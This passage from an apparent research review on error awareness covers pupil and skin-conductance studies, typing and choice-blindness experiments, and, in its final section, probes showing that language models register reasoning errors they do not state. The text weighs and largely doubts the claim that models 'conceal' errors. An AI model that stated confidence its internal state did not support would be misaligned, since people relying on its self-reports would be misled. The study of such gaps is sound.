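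A larger study, *Pupil dilation as a physiological marker of metacognitive processes* (Lenzoni, Horngacher and colleagues, 2026), used a version of the word task in which people said after every trial whether they had made an error. In 48 people, the pupil response between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the press averaged 1.36 standardised units on reported errors, 0.88 on unreported errors and 0.12 on correct responses. The question came at least 2.5 seconds after the press, so the movement needed to answer it cannot explain these differences.

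Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that the body reacts to errors people deny, because the pupils responded clearly to unreported errors. But all the errors were presses to words that required holding back, which made up only a quarter of the words. The researchers measured the pupil from the moment of a press, so the correct responses must have been presses to ordinary words. The rarer words could have widened the pupils because they were unexpected, or because their colour and meaning conflicted, even if the brain had not registered an error. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare unreported errors with trials where people correctly held back, as O'Connell and colleagues did for skin conductance.

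The sizes of the responses are also hard to interpret. Lenzoni and colleagues rescaled each trial's recording to have the same amount of variation, which can make a small, smooth pupil widening look as large as a big one. A typical participant also left only about nine errors unreported.

The same people did three other tasks in which they rated their confidence in each answer. Their pupils widened more during the rating when they were more confident. This surprised Lenzoni and colleagues, because an earlier study had found larger pupils before low-confidence responses. They think the earlier measurement reflected the effort of deciding, while theirs reflected attention during the rating. A wide pupil therefore does not necessarily mean that a person has doubts or has made an error.

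| Experiment | Measure | Reported errors | Unreported errors | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wessel and colleagues | Heart rate | Slowed more than on correct trials | No significant difference from correct trials | Correct eye movements |
| O'Connell and colleagues | Rise in skin conductance (microsiemens) | 0.243 | 0.080 | 0.203 when correctly holding back |
| Harsay and colleagues | Change in pupil size (percentage points) | +0.6 | −0.1 | None |
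| Lenzoni and colleagues | Pupil response (standardised) | 1.36 | 0.88 | 0.12 after correct presses |

These bodily responses depend mostly on whether the person reports the error, so they are weaker evidence of unnoticed error detection than the ERN. In the experiment by O'Connell and colleagues, the ERN was as large on unreported errors as on reported ones, but skin conductance rose only a third as much on unreported errors. The first three samples had 23 people or fewer, so they may have missed small responses to unreported errors. The brain could also detect an error without the body reacting. If a bodily response starts only when the evidence of an error is strong, it has its own threshold, as the report does, and will be absent on many of the errors that go unreported.

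### Errors as salient events

The body may respond to a noticed error as it does to any other important event. Much of the research on this concerns the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the frontal and temporal lobes that processes signals from inside the body. The review *Error awareness and the insula* notes that in one antisaccade study, the front of the insula was the only brain area whose activity differed between reported and unreported errors. The same part is often active when heart rate or skin conductance changes.

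*Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* compared the two kinds of event in the same 14 people. Besides the antisaccade task, they watched a series of Os and pressed a button whenever an X appeared. Between 3 and 17 Os separated successive Xs, and an X should stand out more after a longer wait. The areas that responded more strongly to an X after a longer wait overlapped with those that were more active on reported errors than on unreported ones. The overlap included the front of the right insula, the anterior cingulate cortex, the thalamus and the brainstem.

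People whose front insula responded more strongly in one task also tended to have a stronger response there in the other (r = .50). With 14 people, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to .8, and the correlation was not significantly higher than the one for the back of the insula. A stricter analysis, which looked for overlap within each person's brain, found it in the cingulate cortex and thalamus but not in the insula, so errors and rare letters may activate neighbouring parts of the insula.

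In 2018, Harsay and colleagues again found more activity in the front of the right insula on reported errors. This is probably not an independent replication, because both papers report an identical check of pupil size in 23 people.

The much larger study by Dali and colleagues gives less support for a special role of the front of the insula. Brain activity was stronger on reported errors in seventeen clusters, so the difference does not seem specific to the insula. One cluster was in the insula, but it was on the left side, and its centre lay slightly behind the line that the 2012 study used to separate front from back.

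If noticing an error is like noticing a rare stimulus, the bodily response is a sign that something important caught the person's attention. People also show a skin conductance response when they correctly hold back, which fits this view because they may be reacting to recognising the unusual word, without having made an error.

### Whether arousal comes before or after awareness

People may notice an error partly because they sense their body reacting to it. *An aware error is a salient event*, a conference abstract from Ghent University, proposes that the front of the insula uses bodily signals to make errors stand out. Wessel and colleagues also thought that early bodily changes might be one of several kinds of evidence that together produce awareness, but they said their experiments could not show whether the bodily changes or the awareness came first.

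People probably don't usually rely on sweating or a slower heart to notice their errors, because they can report errors too quickly. In a similar word task, Murphy and colleagues let people report errors immediately, and the reports usually took little more than half a second. Skin conductance has usually not begun to change by then, and many people's hearts will not have completed another beat. Bodily feedback could still help when people are unsure and have more time, as in experiments that delay the question. The timing is weaker evidence against a role for arousal in the brain, which could use its own increase in alertness before the heart or skin responds.

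Harsay and colleagues found that, on trials with unreported errors, the pupils were larger in the second before the circle appeared, although the evidence is weak (two-tailed p of about .10). Because this difference came before the error, it cannot result from noticing the error. The pupils also fluctuated more around the time of unreported errors. Harsay and colleagues interpret both results as signs that people were less engaged in the task.

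O'Connell and colleagues found a related pattern in the EEG. People with more slow brain waves relative to fast ones, a ratio that tends to rise with drowsiness, reported fewer of their errors (r = −.48; 95% interval about −.03 to −.77). They also had a smaller Pe, but their ERN did not differ significantly.

The two results seem to conflict. Both large pupils and a high proportion of slow waves went with unreported errors, but large pupils usually indicate high arousal, while a high proportion of slow waves indicates low arousal. Harsay and colleagues appeal to the idea that people perform best at medium arousal and worse when it is very low or very high. That could explain both results, but it could also explain nearly any other pair unless researchers establish where each person falls on the curve relating arousal to performance.

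These findings suggest that alertness before an error affects whether people report it, but they do not show that the body's reaction to the error helps people notice it. Alertness could also change which errors people make, since an inattentive person may make more errors that are hard to notice.

Drugs offer a more direct test, but the results conflict. Lenzoni and colleagues describe two studies of propranolol, which blocks some of the receptors for noradrenaline. It improved people's ability to judge whether their answers were right in one study and impaired it in the other. Atomoxetine, which raises noradrenaline levels, had no effect on this ability in a third study. Propranolol acts on both the brain and the heart, so even a consistent effect would not have shown which of them mattered.

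The opposite view, that noticing an error produces the arousal, fits the timing and the weak responses to unreported errors. Surgeons who stimulated the insula of patients with epilepsy changed the activity of their hearts, so signals can travel in this direction. But the same timing and weak responses would appear if noticing did not cause the arousal. Strong evidence of an error could separately trigger a bodily response and make a person more likely to report the error. Lenzoni and colleagues cite a 2018 antisaccade experiment by Wessel, Dolan and Hollingworth in which pupils widened more on reported errors when people were more certain they had made an error. This result would be expected whether arousal depends on the evidence or on the person's awareness.

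Wessel and colleagues suggested changing people's willingness to report errors, as Steinhauser and Yeung did with money. Measuring pupil size in such an experiment could show whether pupils respond to the evidence of an error or to the decision that one has occurred. To test whether feedback from the body contributes to awareness of errors, researchers could give people a drug that blocks the heart's response without entering the brain, and see whether they then report fewer errors they have made.

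## Altered outcomes in typing and choice experiments

In other experiments, researchers secretly change the result of a person's action, so that someone who pressed the right key sees the wrong letter, or someone who chose one photograph receives another. People's reports then show whether they judge by what they did or by what they see.

### Errors that the computer corrects or inserts

In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists*, Logan and Crump (2010) had skilled typists copy single words. The letters appeared on the screen as they typed, but the computer corrected some of their errors and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly.

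The typists slowed down after pressing a wrong key, even when the computer showed the right letter. They did not slow down after an inserted error, when they had pressed the right key but saw the wrong letter. Their speed therefore depended on whether they had pressed the right key. According to *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, Snyder and colleagues later confirmed that typists do not slow down after inserted errors.

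The typists' reports depended instead on what the screen showed. Logan and Crump asked about errors increasingly explicitly across three experiments. In the first, they questioned typists only at the end of the session. In the second, typists said after every word whether they had typed it correctly, and they mostly accepted blame for inserted errors and took credit for corrected ones. In the third, the researchers warned typists about the changes and gave them four answers to choose from: a correct word, their own error, an error the computer had inserted, or an error it had corrected. The warning helped typists recognise inserted errors, but they still often took credit for corrected ones.

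Logan and Crump concluded that typists detect errors at two levels. In their account, an outer loop chooses the words and checks the screen, while an inner loop produces the keystrokes and checks the fingers. Slowing comes from the inner loop and reports come mainly from the outer one.

Trusting the screen is usually sensible, because the letter on it normally matches the key pressed. A typist who feels a slip but then sees the right letter may decide the feeling was wrong. The second experiment therefore doesn't show that typists have no access to the evidence from their fingers. The third is more informative, because the typists knew the screen could be wrong. Even then, an inserted error, unlike a corrected one, gave them a visible reason to think back over what they had typed.

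Slowing is also an imperfect sign of error detection. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* (Pinet and Nozari, 2022) reports an online typing experiment in which people started typing 392 milliseconds after the cue on words they mistyped and 318 milliseconds after it on words they typed correctly. Some words are therefore slow before any error occurs. This early slowness cannot explain a sudden slowing just after a wrong key, but a misplaced finger might, since it may take longer to reach the next key.

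### Letting go of the wrong key

People release a wrong key sooner than a correct one, which is more direct evidence of a fast reaction to errors. Pfister and colleagues recorded EEG from 30 people who had 600 milliseconds to classify a letter by pressing a left or right key. Participants held the key for 120 milliseconds on errors and 142 milliseconds on the correct responses around them. The researchers think the brain detects the error and cancels the press while it is still under way.

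The ERN was larger and peaked earlier when people ended a wrong press sooner. It was −4.18 microvolts and peaked after 52 milliseconds on each person's shorter wrong presses, compared with −1.16 microvolts and 75 milliseconds on the longer ones.

Shorter presses alone do not prove that the brain cancels errors. The researchers simulated the task with a standard model of the ERN, in which the correct response inhibits the wrong one, so wrong responses end sooner without a separate process to cancel them. Better evidence comes from separating brain activity timed to the key press from activity timed to the release. Errors and correct responses differed by about 10 microvolts at the press and 1.5 at the release, and the model reproduced only the difference at the press.

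The link between the ERN and the release is only a correlation. A brain that registers an error strongly might produce both a larger ERN and a quicker release, without the process behind the ERN causing the release. The researchers also did not ask people whether they had noticed their errors. The experiment does show that a fast error signal could help stop a wrong movement within about a tenth of a second, long before the person could report anything.

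### Corrections that typists deny

Typists sometimes correct an error and then deny having made it. Pinet and Nozari tested 60 people in one study and 85 in another. Participants heard a word of seven or eight letters, had 1.8 seconds to type it, and then said whether they had made an error. The researchers stressed in the instructions that a corrected error still counted.

In the first study, people denied making an error on 173 of the 900 trials where they had used the backspace key to correct one (19.2%). In the second, they had to type out "yes" or "no" instead of pressing one key, and the figure fell to 394 of 3,817 (10.3%). The researchers then asked whether people had tried to correct anything. In 61% of the cases where people had denied making an error, they also denied trying to correct anything.

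Some of the denials were probably mistakes in answering. People also made the opposite mistake on 825 trials, saying they had tried to correct an error when they had not touched the backspace key. Other denials may have come from people judging by the screen, since a successful correction leaves the right word there.

Pinet and Nozari argue that people who denied making a correction had not simply forgotten it. People usually forget the middle of a list most, so forgotten corrections should cluster in the middle of words. Denied and reported corrections had almost the same average position (5.47 and 5.49 letters from the end; p = .30), but this comparison cannot test the prediction because a cluster in the middle need not change the average. The finding that denials were most common at the beginning and end of words is more relevant. Even so, people may not remember typing corrections in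 the same way as items on a list.

### Choices that people did not make

In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People objected to only 13% of the switches at the time, and some gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. When the researchers asked afterwards, people still had not reported 70% of the switches, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*.

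The researchers called this choice blindness. It differs from a slip because the person did what they intended, and only the outcome was wrong. People who say nothing may have missed the switch, or may have noticed it and kept quiet.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two computer experiments. In the first, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the one they thought had scored higher in a competition. On eight trials, the computer later showed them the photograph they had not chosen. They looked at it for five seconds while a camera recorded their pupils, and then explained their choice aloud. The second experiment used black-and-white faces and had 23 participants.

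At the end, the researchers told participants about the switches and asked them to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Switches people reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Reported switches they also picked out later | 86% | 53% |
| Unreported switches they picked out later | 83% | 29% |
| Unswitched pairs they wrongly picked out | 3% | 9% |

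With the photographs, people later identified unreported switches almost as often as reported ones. With the faces, they identified far fewer of the unreported ones. But they also failed to identify nearly half of the switches they had reported, so the later test missed many switches that people had noticed.

The reported switches can be used to correct for this. Suppose people remember a switch they noticed equally well whether or not they mentioned it, and pick out unnoticed switches only as often as unswitched pairs. The share of unreported switches that they noticed is then

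(U − F) / (R − F),

where U is the share of unreported switches they later picked out, R is the same share for reported switches, and F is the share of unswitched pairs they wrongly picked out. This gives 96% for the photographs and 47% for the faces.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Mentioning a switch probably makes it easier to remember, which would make the estimates too low. They could also be too high, because people may work out afterwards that a switch happened. Someone who remembers choosing a beach and later explaining why they chose a mountain can identify that pair once they know about the switches, even if they noticed nothing at the time.

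The answers people gave before the researchers told them about the switches avoid this second problem. When asked whether anything about the experiment had been special, 30 of the 41 people in the photograph experiment and 11 of the 20 in the face experiment mentioned the changes. After the explanation, everyone who answered in either experiment said they had noticed, so the explanation probably made some people more willing to say so.

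People also gave plausible reasons for not reporting a switch. Nine of the ten who never mentioned one while looking at the photographs said they had thought the switches were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made a mistake. These answers fit the increase in reports from one switch to the next, since a repeated mismatch is harder to dismiss as a wrong key press.

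### What the pupils add

In both experiments, people's pupils were wider when they saw a switched picture than when they saw the one they had chosen. For the photographs, the difference was 0.65 standardised units on switches people reported at the time and 0.53 on those they identified only afterwards. On switches they never identified, it was 0.25 and not significant, but there were only 16 such trials. For the faces, the differences were 0.52, 0.85 and 0.53, in the same order, and all were significant.

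Pupil size also helped to identify whether the computer had switched the picture on a given trial, with 65.5% accuracy for the photographs and 60.8% for the faces. Always giving the more common answer would have been correct just over 50% of the time. Pupil size did not predict which switches people would report. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people were surprised by the switches whether or not they mentioned them.

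But a wider pupil cannot show whether a person knew what was wrong. The most useful test is the switched faces that people neither reported nor identified later. If people noticed some of these switches and then forgot them, the estimate above puts that share at about a third. If only those switches widened the pupils, the average difference should have been about 0.16. The measured difference was 0.53, but its 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.92, so forgetting could still explain the result.

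The pupils might also be responding to the picture rather than the switch. A switched picture is always one the person rejected, so they probably like it less and may have looked at it less before choosing. Matching the pictures for brightness, as the researchers did, does not remove these differences. Showing people some rejected pictures labeled as not chosen would help separate the two effects.

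An earlier eye-tracking study reached a different conclusion. *Observing and influencing preferences in real time* (Pärnamets, 2015) describes an experiment in which 76 people each made 36 choices between two faces. In eight of these trials, the computer switched the chosen face for the other one. When shown the face they had supposedly chosen, participants either selected the feature that had mattered most to them or said that they preferred the other face, which counted as detecting the switch. They detected 59% of the switches. On those trials, they responded faster, had wider pupils, and looked less at the face and more at the possible answers than when they accepted the switch.

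Pärnamets argues that people who notice a switch but keep quiet should behave much like people who report one. Behavior on accepted switches was more like behavior on ordinary trials, and participants sat alone at a computer, so they had less reason to be embarrassed. But people who have decided to select "the other face" will naturally look at the answers, and they can respond faster because they need not compare features. The differences between reported and accepted switches may therefore come from deciding to object rather than from noticing the switch.

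Grassi and colleagues report that in a 2023 version of this study, pupils were also wider on accepted switches than on ordinary trials, but narrower than on reported ones. The researchers who ran that version thought this reflected mental effort without awareness of the switch. Grassi and colleagues suspect that people had noticed some of the accepted switches without reporting them. A mixture of noticed and unnoticed switches would produce the same intermediate average, and the researchers did not test people's memory for the switches afterwards.

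### Asking during the task

Forgetting could matter here in two ways. People might forget their original choice before they see the false one, and so have nothing to compare it with, or they might notice the switch and later forget it.

In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate how likeable 20 faces were on ten-point scales, and later showed them three of their ratings shifted by three points. People missed about 41% of the changes. But when the researchers told them about the changes and asked for their original ratings, participants gave the altered rating in only 3% of cases. So people often accept an altered answer without permanently replacing the original in memory.

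Asking during the task gives people little time to forget a switch they have just seen. A direct question also makes it harder for them to stay silent about it. If someone then denies that the picture has changed and their pupils still widen, it is more plausible that they were surprised without noticing the change. But asking also prompts people to look for changes.

In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) asked for a less direct judgement during a large online political survey in Argentina. Participants rated how much they agreed with 12 statements. The website then showed them some of their answers again, with two moved to the opposite side of the scale, and asked how confident they were in each answer and whether they wanted to change it. Participants kept 55% of the 4,848 altered answers, but were less confident in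 these than in unaltered answers.

Forgetting cannot explain this result, because people gave their confidence while looking at the altered answer. Rieznik and colleagues call the result unconscious detection. However, the website moved every altered answer to just beyond the middle of the scale, and people may report less confidence in a mild opinion than in a strong one even if they have noticed nothing. They may also have noticed the change and not cared enough to correct it.

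Social expectations also affect what people report. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) asked 77 students to choose between faces in 15 trials and switched their choice in three of them. Every trial offered a button for "I chose the other card". After the first switch, some students saw a fake computer error, which an actor playing the experimenter fixed either competently or incompetently. On the second switch, 44% of students who had seen the incompetent experimenter pressed the button, compared with 11% who had seen the competent one and 13% who had seen no error. By the third switch, the groups no longer differed significantly.

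In the incompetent-experimenter group, the share of switches that students reported rose from 11% before the error to 44% after it. A greater willingness to object on weaker evidence explains this rise poorly. These students falsely objected to about 2.5% of ordinary trials overall. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, lowering the reporting threshold enough to produce the rise would also have raised false objections to about 19%, but they stayed below 5%. The students either started checking the faces more carefully or had already been noticing switches without saying so. The calculation is rough because the group had only 27 people and one switch at each point.

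People who accept a switched choice are probably not all noticing the switch and keeping quiet. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), 80 people saw two faces for three seconds before the computer covered them with card backs. They moved a cursor to the card hiding the face they preferred, were shown a face again, and could then press a button to say they preferred the other one. They accepted the wrong face on 77% of trials when the computer had switched the faces, but on only 27% when it forced the cursor onto the wrong card and showed the face behind it. The same people could object in the same way in both cases, so a general reluctance to complain cannot explain the difference. But people may find it easier to blame the computer when they see the cursor go to the wrong card.

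Vogel and colleagues also combined the two changes, so that the cursor went to the wrong card but the face people wanted appeared there. People rejected that face on 59% of trials. Many evidently did not remember their choice well enough to recognise it in the wrong location, which suggests that people do fail to notice at least some of the switches they accept.

This result also limits what the typing experiments show about reports. The typists judged their accuracy mainly by the word on the screen, while these participants often rejected the right result because of how they had reached it. But the participants could see the cursor go off course as well as feel that it was not following their hand. The cursor's position and the face were both visible, so they may have relied on the first over the second without giving much weight to the hand movement itself.

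## Reasoning errors that probes detect and language models do not state

A language model can work through a mathematics problem in writing, make a mistake halfway through, and state the wrong answer with full confidence. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden states behind such solutions. In one model, the probe separated wrong solutions from right ones far better than the model's own confidence ratings did. They concluded that the model detects its errors and "conceals" them, which is a stronger claim than their measurements support.

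### A probe trained on 100 problems

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a freely available model with 3 billion parameters. It solved competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 dataset in numbered steps that ended with an answer. Yuan and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of each solution to 100 problems and trained a probe to tell wrong solutions from right ones. They did this at several layers and kept the layer with the best results in cross-validation (training on four fifths of the problems, scoring the other fifth, and repeating until every problem had been scored). They then used the probe to score solutions to 200 new problems. They measured stated confidence by asking the model to rate its answer from 1 (very uncertain) to 5 (very confident).

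| Signal of an error (Qwen2.5-3B) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.95 |
| Disagreement among five sampled solutions | 0.82 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is right | 0.72 |
| Token probability of the solution | 0.68 |
| Stated confidence | 0.67 |

The model rated its wrong solutions 4.55 on average and its right ones 4.87. The ratings therefore carried some information, but nearly all were at the top of the scale. On 65% of wrong solutions, the model gave a rating of 4 or 5 while the probe's estimated chance of an error was above one half.

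The result varies a great deal between models:

| Model | Answers right | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.94 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.76 | not reported |
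| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.96 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.98 | not reported |

Only the 3B model reached 0.95 on new problems, and the other four models tested on them scored between 0.72 and 0.85. The largest model's 0.98 comes from cross-validation on the same 100 problems that the researchers used to choose the layer. The smallest model scored 0.92 under that procedure but only 0.72 on new problems.

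It is also odd that the 72B model solved fewer problems than the 3B model from the same family, so some of its "errors" may not have been errors of reasoning. The researchers capped the length of solutions. A solution cut off by the cap has no final answer to mark as right, and it ends mid-sentence, which a probe on the last token could detect without any information about the mathematics. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that a length limit had distorted an earlier experiment on school mathematics in this way. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct, while with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the marking program could read were correct. Yuan and colleagues found no significant difference in length between right and wrong text from the 3B model, which counts against this explanation for that model, but they report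 no such check for the larger models.

The probes trained on mathematics did not pick up a general sign of being wrong. They scored only 0.54 and 0.55 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. New probes trained on those questions scored 0.54 for the 3B model and 0.69 for the 7B model on questions they had not seen.

### Hard problems and failed attempts

A probe can also reach a high AUROC just by recognising hard problems. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones once each, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. A score that only marks each problem as easy or hard will rank a random wrong answer above a random right one in 81% of pairs and tie in another 18%, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. But every attempt at the same problem gets the same score, so the score can't distinguish a right attempt from a wrong one at that problem.

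Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems),

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. With one attempt per problem, as in the main test by Yuan and colleagues, λ is 0, so the whole score comes from comparing different problems.

Predictions based on a problem's difficulty alone can score as high as many probes. Bulut took 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, and predicted whether each was right using only the results of other attempts at the same problem. Most problems had just one other attempt, yet the AUROC was 0.873.

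Bulut then rebuilt an earlier experiment in which a probe predicted success from the first few tokens of a solution. Across problems, the rebuilt probe had an AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts to compare, its AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing. A probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem found a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.556 after 32 tokens, and most of that signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed.

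Yuan and colleagues tested whether their full-solution probes could distinguish right from wrong solutions to the same problem. They sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores wherever a problem had both right and wrong solutions, which left 13 to 24 problems per model. The standardised difference (d) was 0.55 for the 3B model, 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.13 for the 14B model and 0.69 for Llama. The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83, which does not match these figures from its table. For the DeepSeek model, the difference was reversed (−0.30) but not significant.

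If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, an AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is again the normal-curve area to the left of a point. For the 3B model, this gives

Φ(0.55/√2) ≈ 0.65,

and the values for the other three models with a positive difference run from about 0.54 to 0.69. So the probe does seem to contain some information about the individual attempt, but much less than 0.95 suggests.

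Kirin's experiment also suggests that a probe can distinguish right from wrong solutions to the same problem. The probe read the hidden states of Ouro, a 2.6B-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token, over the first 48 tokens of solutions that had not yet stated an answer. Given a right and a wrong solution to the same logic question, it scored the right one higher 74% of the time. Question difficulty could not explain this result, since both solutions were to the same question. But a second language model, trained to make the same prediction from the text of those 48 tokens, did about as well, so much of the signal was visible in the writing.

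### What a reader of the text could find

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the text revealed the errors by comparing two classifiers on the first step of each solution from the 3B model. The hidden-state probe had an AUROC of 0.79, and a classifier that used only the words had an AUROC of 0.59. They call the difference of 0.20 the "concealment gap".

The comparison is imprecise, since the 95% interval for the probe runs from 0.63 to 0.84. The probe for whole solutions scored 0.80 in the same analysis, well below the 0.95 in the main test. The paper's statement that the first step gives 98% of the full performance is relative to the 0.80.

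The text classifier was also very simple: it counted words and gave more weight to rare ones, so it could not follow an argument or check arithmetic. In one of the paper's examples, a farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the question is how much milk the farmer collects in a week. The model correctly worked out 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 and rated its confidence 5 out of 5. The probe gave this solution an error score of 0.93. According to the paper, no surface cue distinguishes it from a correct solution, but anyone who reads the second step can see the mistake.

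A better text classifier can perform nearly as well as a hidden-state probe. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) gave a classifier eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked or retraced its work and where the final answer appeared. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78 on a 4B model and 0.77 on an 8B model, compared with 0.81 for the probe on both. The researchers had decided beforehand to count a probe as using information from the hidden states only if it beat the best alternative by 0.05, and the probe fell short of that margin on both models.

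Their probe also missed many of the errors that most resemble slips, in which a solution could still have succeeded until one step, after which almost no continuation reached the right answer. On the 8B model, the probe rated 81% of these solutions as more likely right than wrong. A different probe on the same hidden states rated them as more suspicious than other recoverable failures, while the first had rated them as less suspicious. Which errors a probe misses therefore depends on how researchers train it as well as on what the model represents.

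A probe can also succeed by using cues in the question. For example, if a test mixes easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training, a probe can succeed by recognising recent dates. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models (2026)* therefore compares each probe with a classifier given only features of the question, such as its year, subject and length, and counts only the probe's margin over that classifier as evidence of information inside the model.

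Probes have passed some of these checks. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that a simple measure of text similarity detected false statements almost perfectly on several common benchmarks because of how the benchmarks were built. When they removed this shortcut, most of the 22 detection methods they tested fell to near chance. Only two probes, both trained on hidden states from the upper layers, consistently did better.

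The signal in the first step cannot be a response to an error that the model makes in step four. It may instead reflect that the problem is hard or that the model has chosen a poor approach, so it is more accurate to call it a prediction of failure than error awareness.

### Whether the model conceals its errors

A model conceals an error only if it has information about the error in a form it can use and withholds that information. A gap between two classifiers does not show that the model does either.

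The model may instead have a badly placed threshold for answering. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a 0.6B model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions did not follow, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but even without a probe, the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" separated them with an AUROC of 0.89. The gap tended to be smaller for invalid conclusions, but "yes" always scored higher. Moving the threshold to a value chosen on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

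Villuri and colleagues would call it concealment only if the verdict could be recovered with a probe but not from the output scores. In their logic task, the output scores contained most of the information, and the probe's advantage shrank from 0.08 in the 0.6B model to 0.01 in an 8B model.

A misplaced threshold is unlikely to explain the whole gap in the mathematics experiment. The 3B model's probability for "true" when asked about its answer does not depend on a threshold, and its AUROC was still only 0.72. But a probe can also find information that the model does not use, since the probe learned from marked solutions and the model gave its ratings without such feedback.

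In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say (2026)*, probes recovered well-calibrated confidence from a model whose stated forecasts were overconfident, and the paper attributes the overconfidence to self-report more than to self-knowledge. But training a probe on marked answers tends to calibrate it, so a well-calibrated probe does not show that the model's own estimate was well calibrated. Better ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones is stronger evidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models (2026)* reports that probes on open models beat stated confidence by 0.09 to 0.15 AUROC on factual recall and logical reasoning, so the advantage that Yuan and colleagues found is not limited to their experiment.

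The probes may detect something closer to uncertainty than to awareness of error. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence (2026)* found that a probe failed to detect wrong answers that a model gave consistently. If a model gives five different answers to a question, its hidden states may reflect the competition between them, but if it gives the same wrong answer every time, they may contain nothing that marks the answer as wrong.

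"Unstated" describes these results better than "concealed". It leaves open whether the model could have reported the information.

### Four attempts to correct the errors

Yuan and colleagues next tried to use the signal to improve the models' answers, and none of their four methods worked well.

The first was steering. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, along which solutions look more or less like errors. The researchers changed each hidden state h during generation to

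h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ,

where ŵ is that direction scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction, and larger values push it the opposite way. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53% to at most 56%, then fell to 47% at the strongest setting. The 7B model went from 60% to at most 64%.

Next, they sampled several solutions and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 solutions per problem from the 3B model, this choice was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. At least one of the 12 was right on 88% of problems. For the 7B model, the probe's choice was slightly worse than a random one (70% against 72%). Because all 12 solutions answer the same question, this also tests whether the probe can tell right solutions from wrong ones within a problem. It did poorly, as one would expect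 if much of its high AUROC came from recognising hard problems.

In the third method, the model revised its solutions. Accuracy fell by three percentage points when it revised every solution and rose by one point when it revised only those with wrong answers. Even a perfect error detector would therefore have helped very little, because these models could rarely repair a solution after being told to look for errors.

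The last method was activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. The researchers blended hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. An equal blend cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero and the 7B model's from 33% to 7%.

The paper concludes that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Patching is weak evidence for this, because hidden states from another solution also contain its words, numbers and position in the argument, and inserting them can ruin the text regardless of what the error signal does. A gentler version subtracted only the error direction. It left the 3B model's accuracy at 65% or slightly below but raised the 7B model's from 33% to 47%. The 7B percentages are consistent with a test on 15 attempts, in which case right answers rose from five to seven. A sample that small would be far too small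 to show an improvement or rule one out.

Kirin also failed to improve answers by steering along directions taken from probes. These failures make it less likely that a single direction controls whether the reasoning succeeds, but none of the four methods measured whether the signal affects the confidence a model states.

### Errors that researchers put into the context

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, studied errors that they inserted into the model's work. They wrote pairs of arithmetic problems with two to four steps and presented the first step as the model's own earlier answer. In one problem of each pair, they replaced the correct result of that step with a wrong one, which might be off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. The model then had to continue from there. The method resembles the typing experiment in which the computer inserted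 errors into correctly typed words.

In five setups using models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, probes distinguished altered contexts from clean ones with an AUROC between 0.985 and 0.997. Holding out whole problems from training barely changed the result. When one type of error was left out of training, probes still detected that type with an AUROC of at least 0.916.
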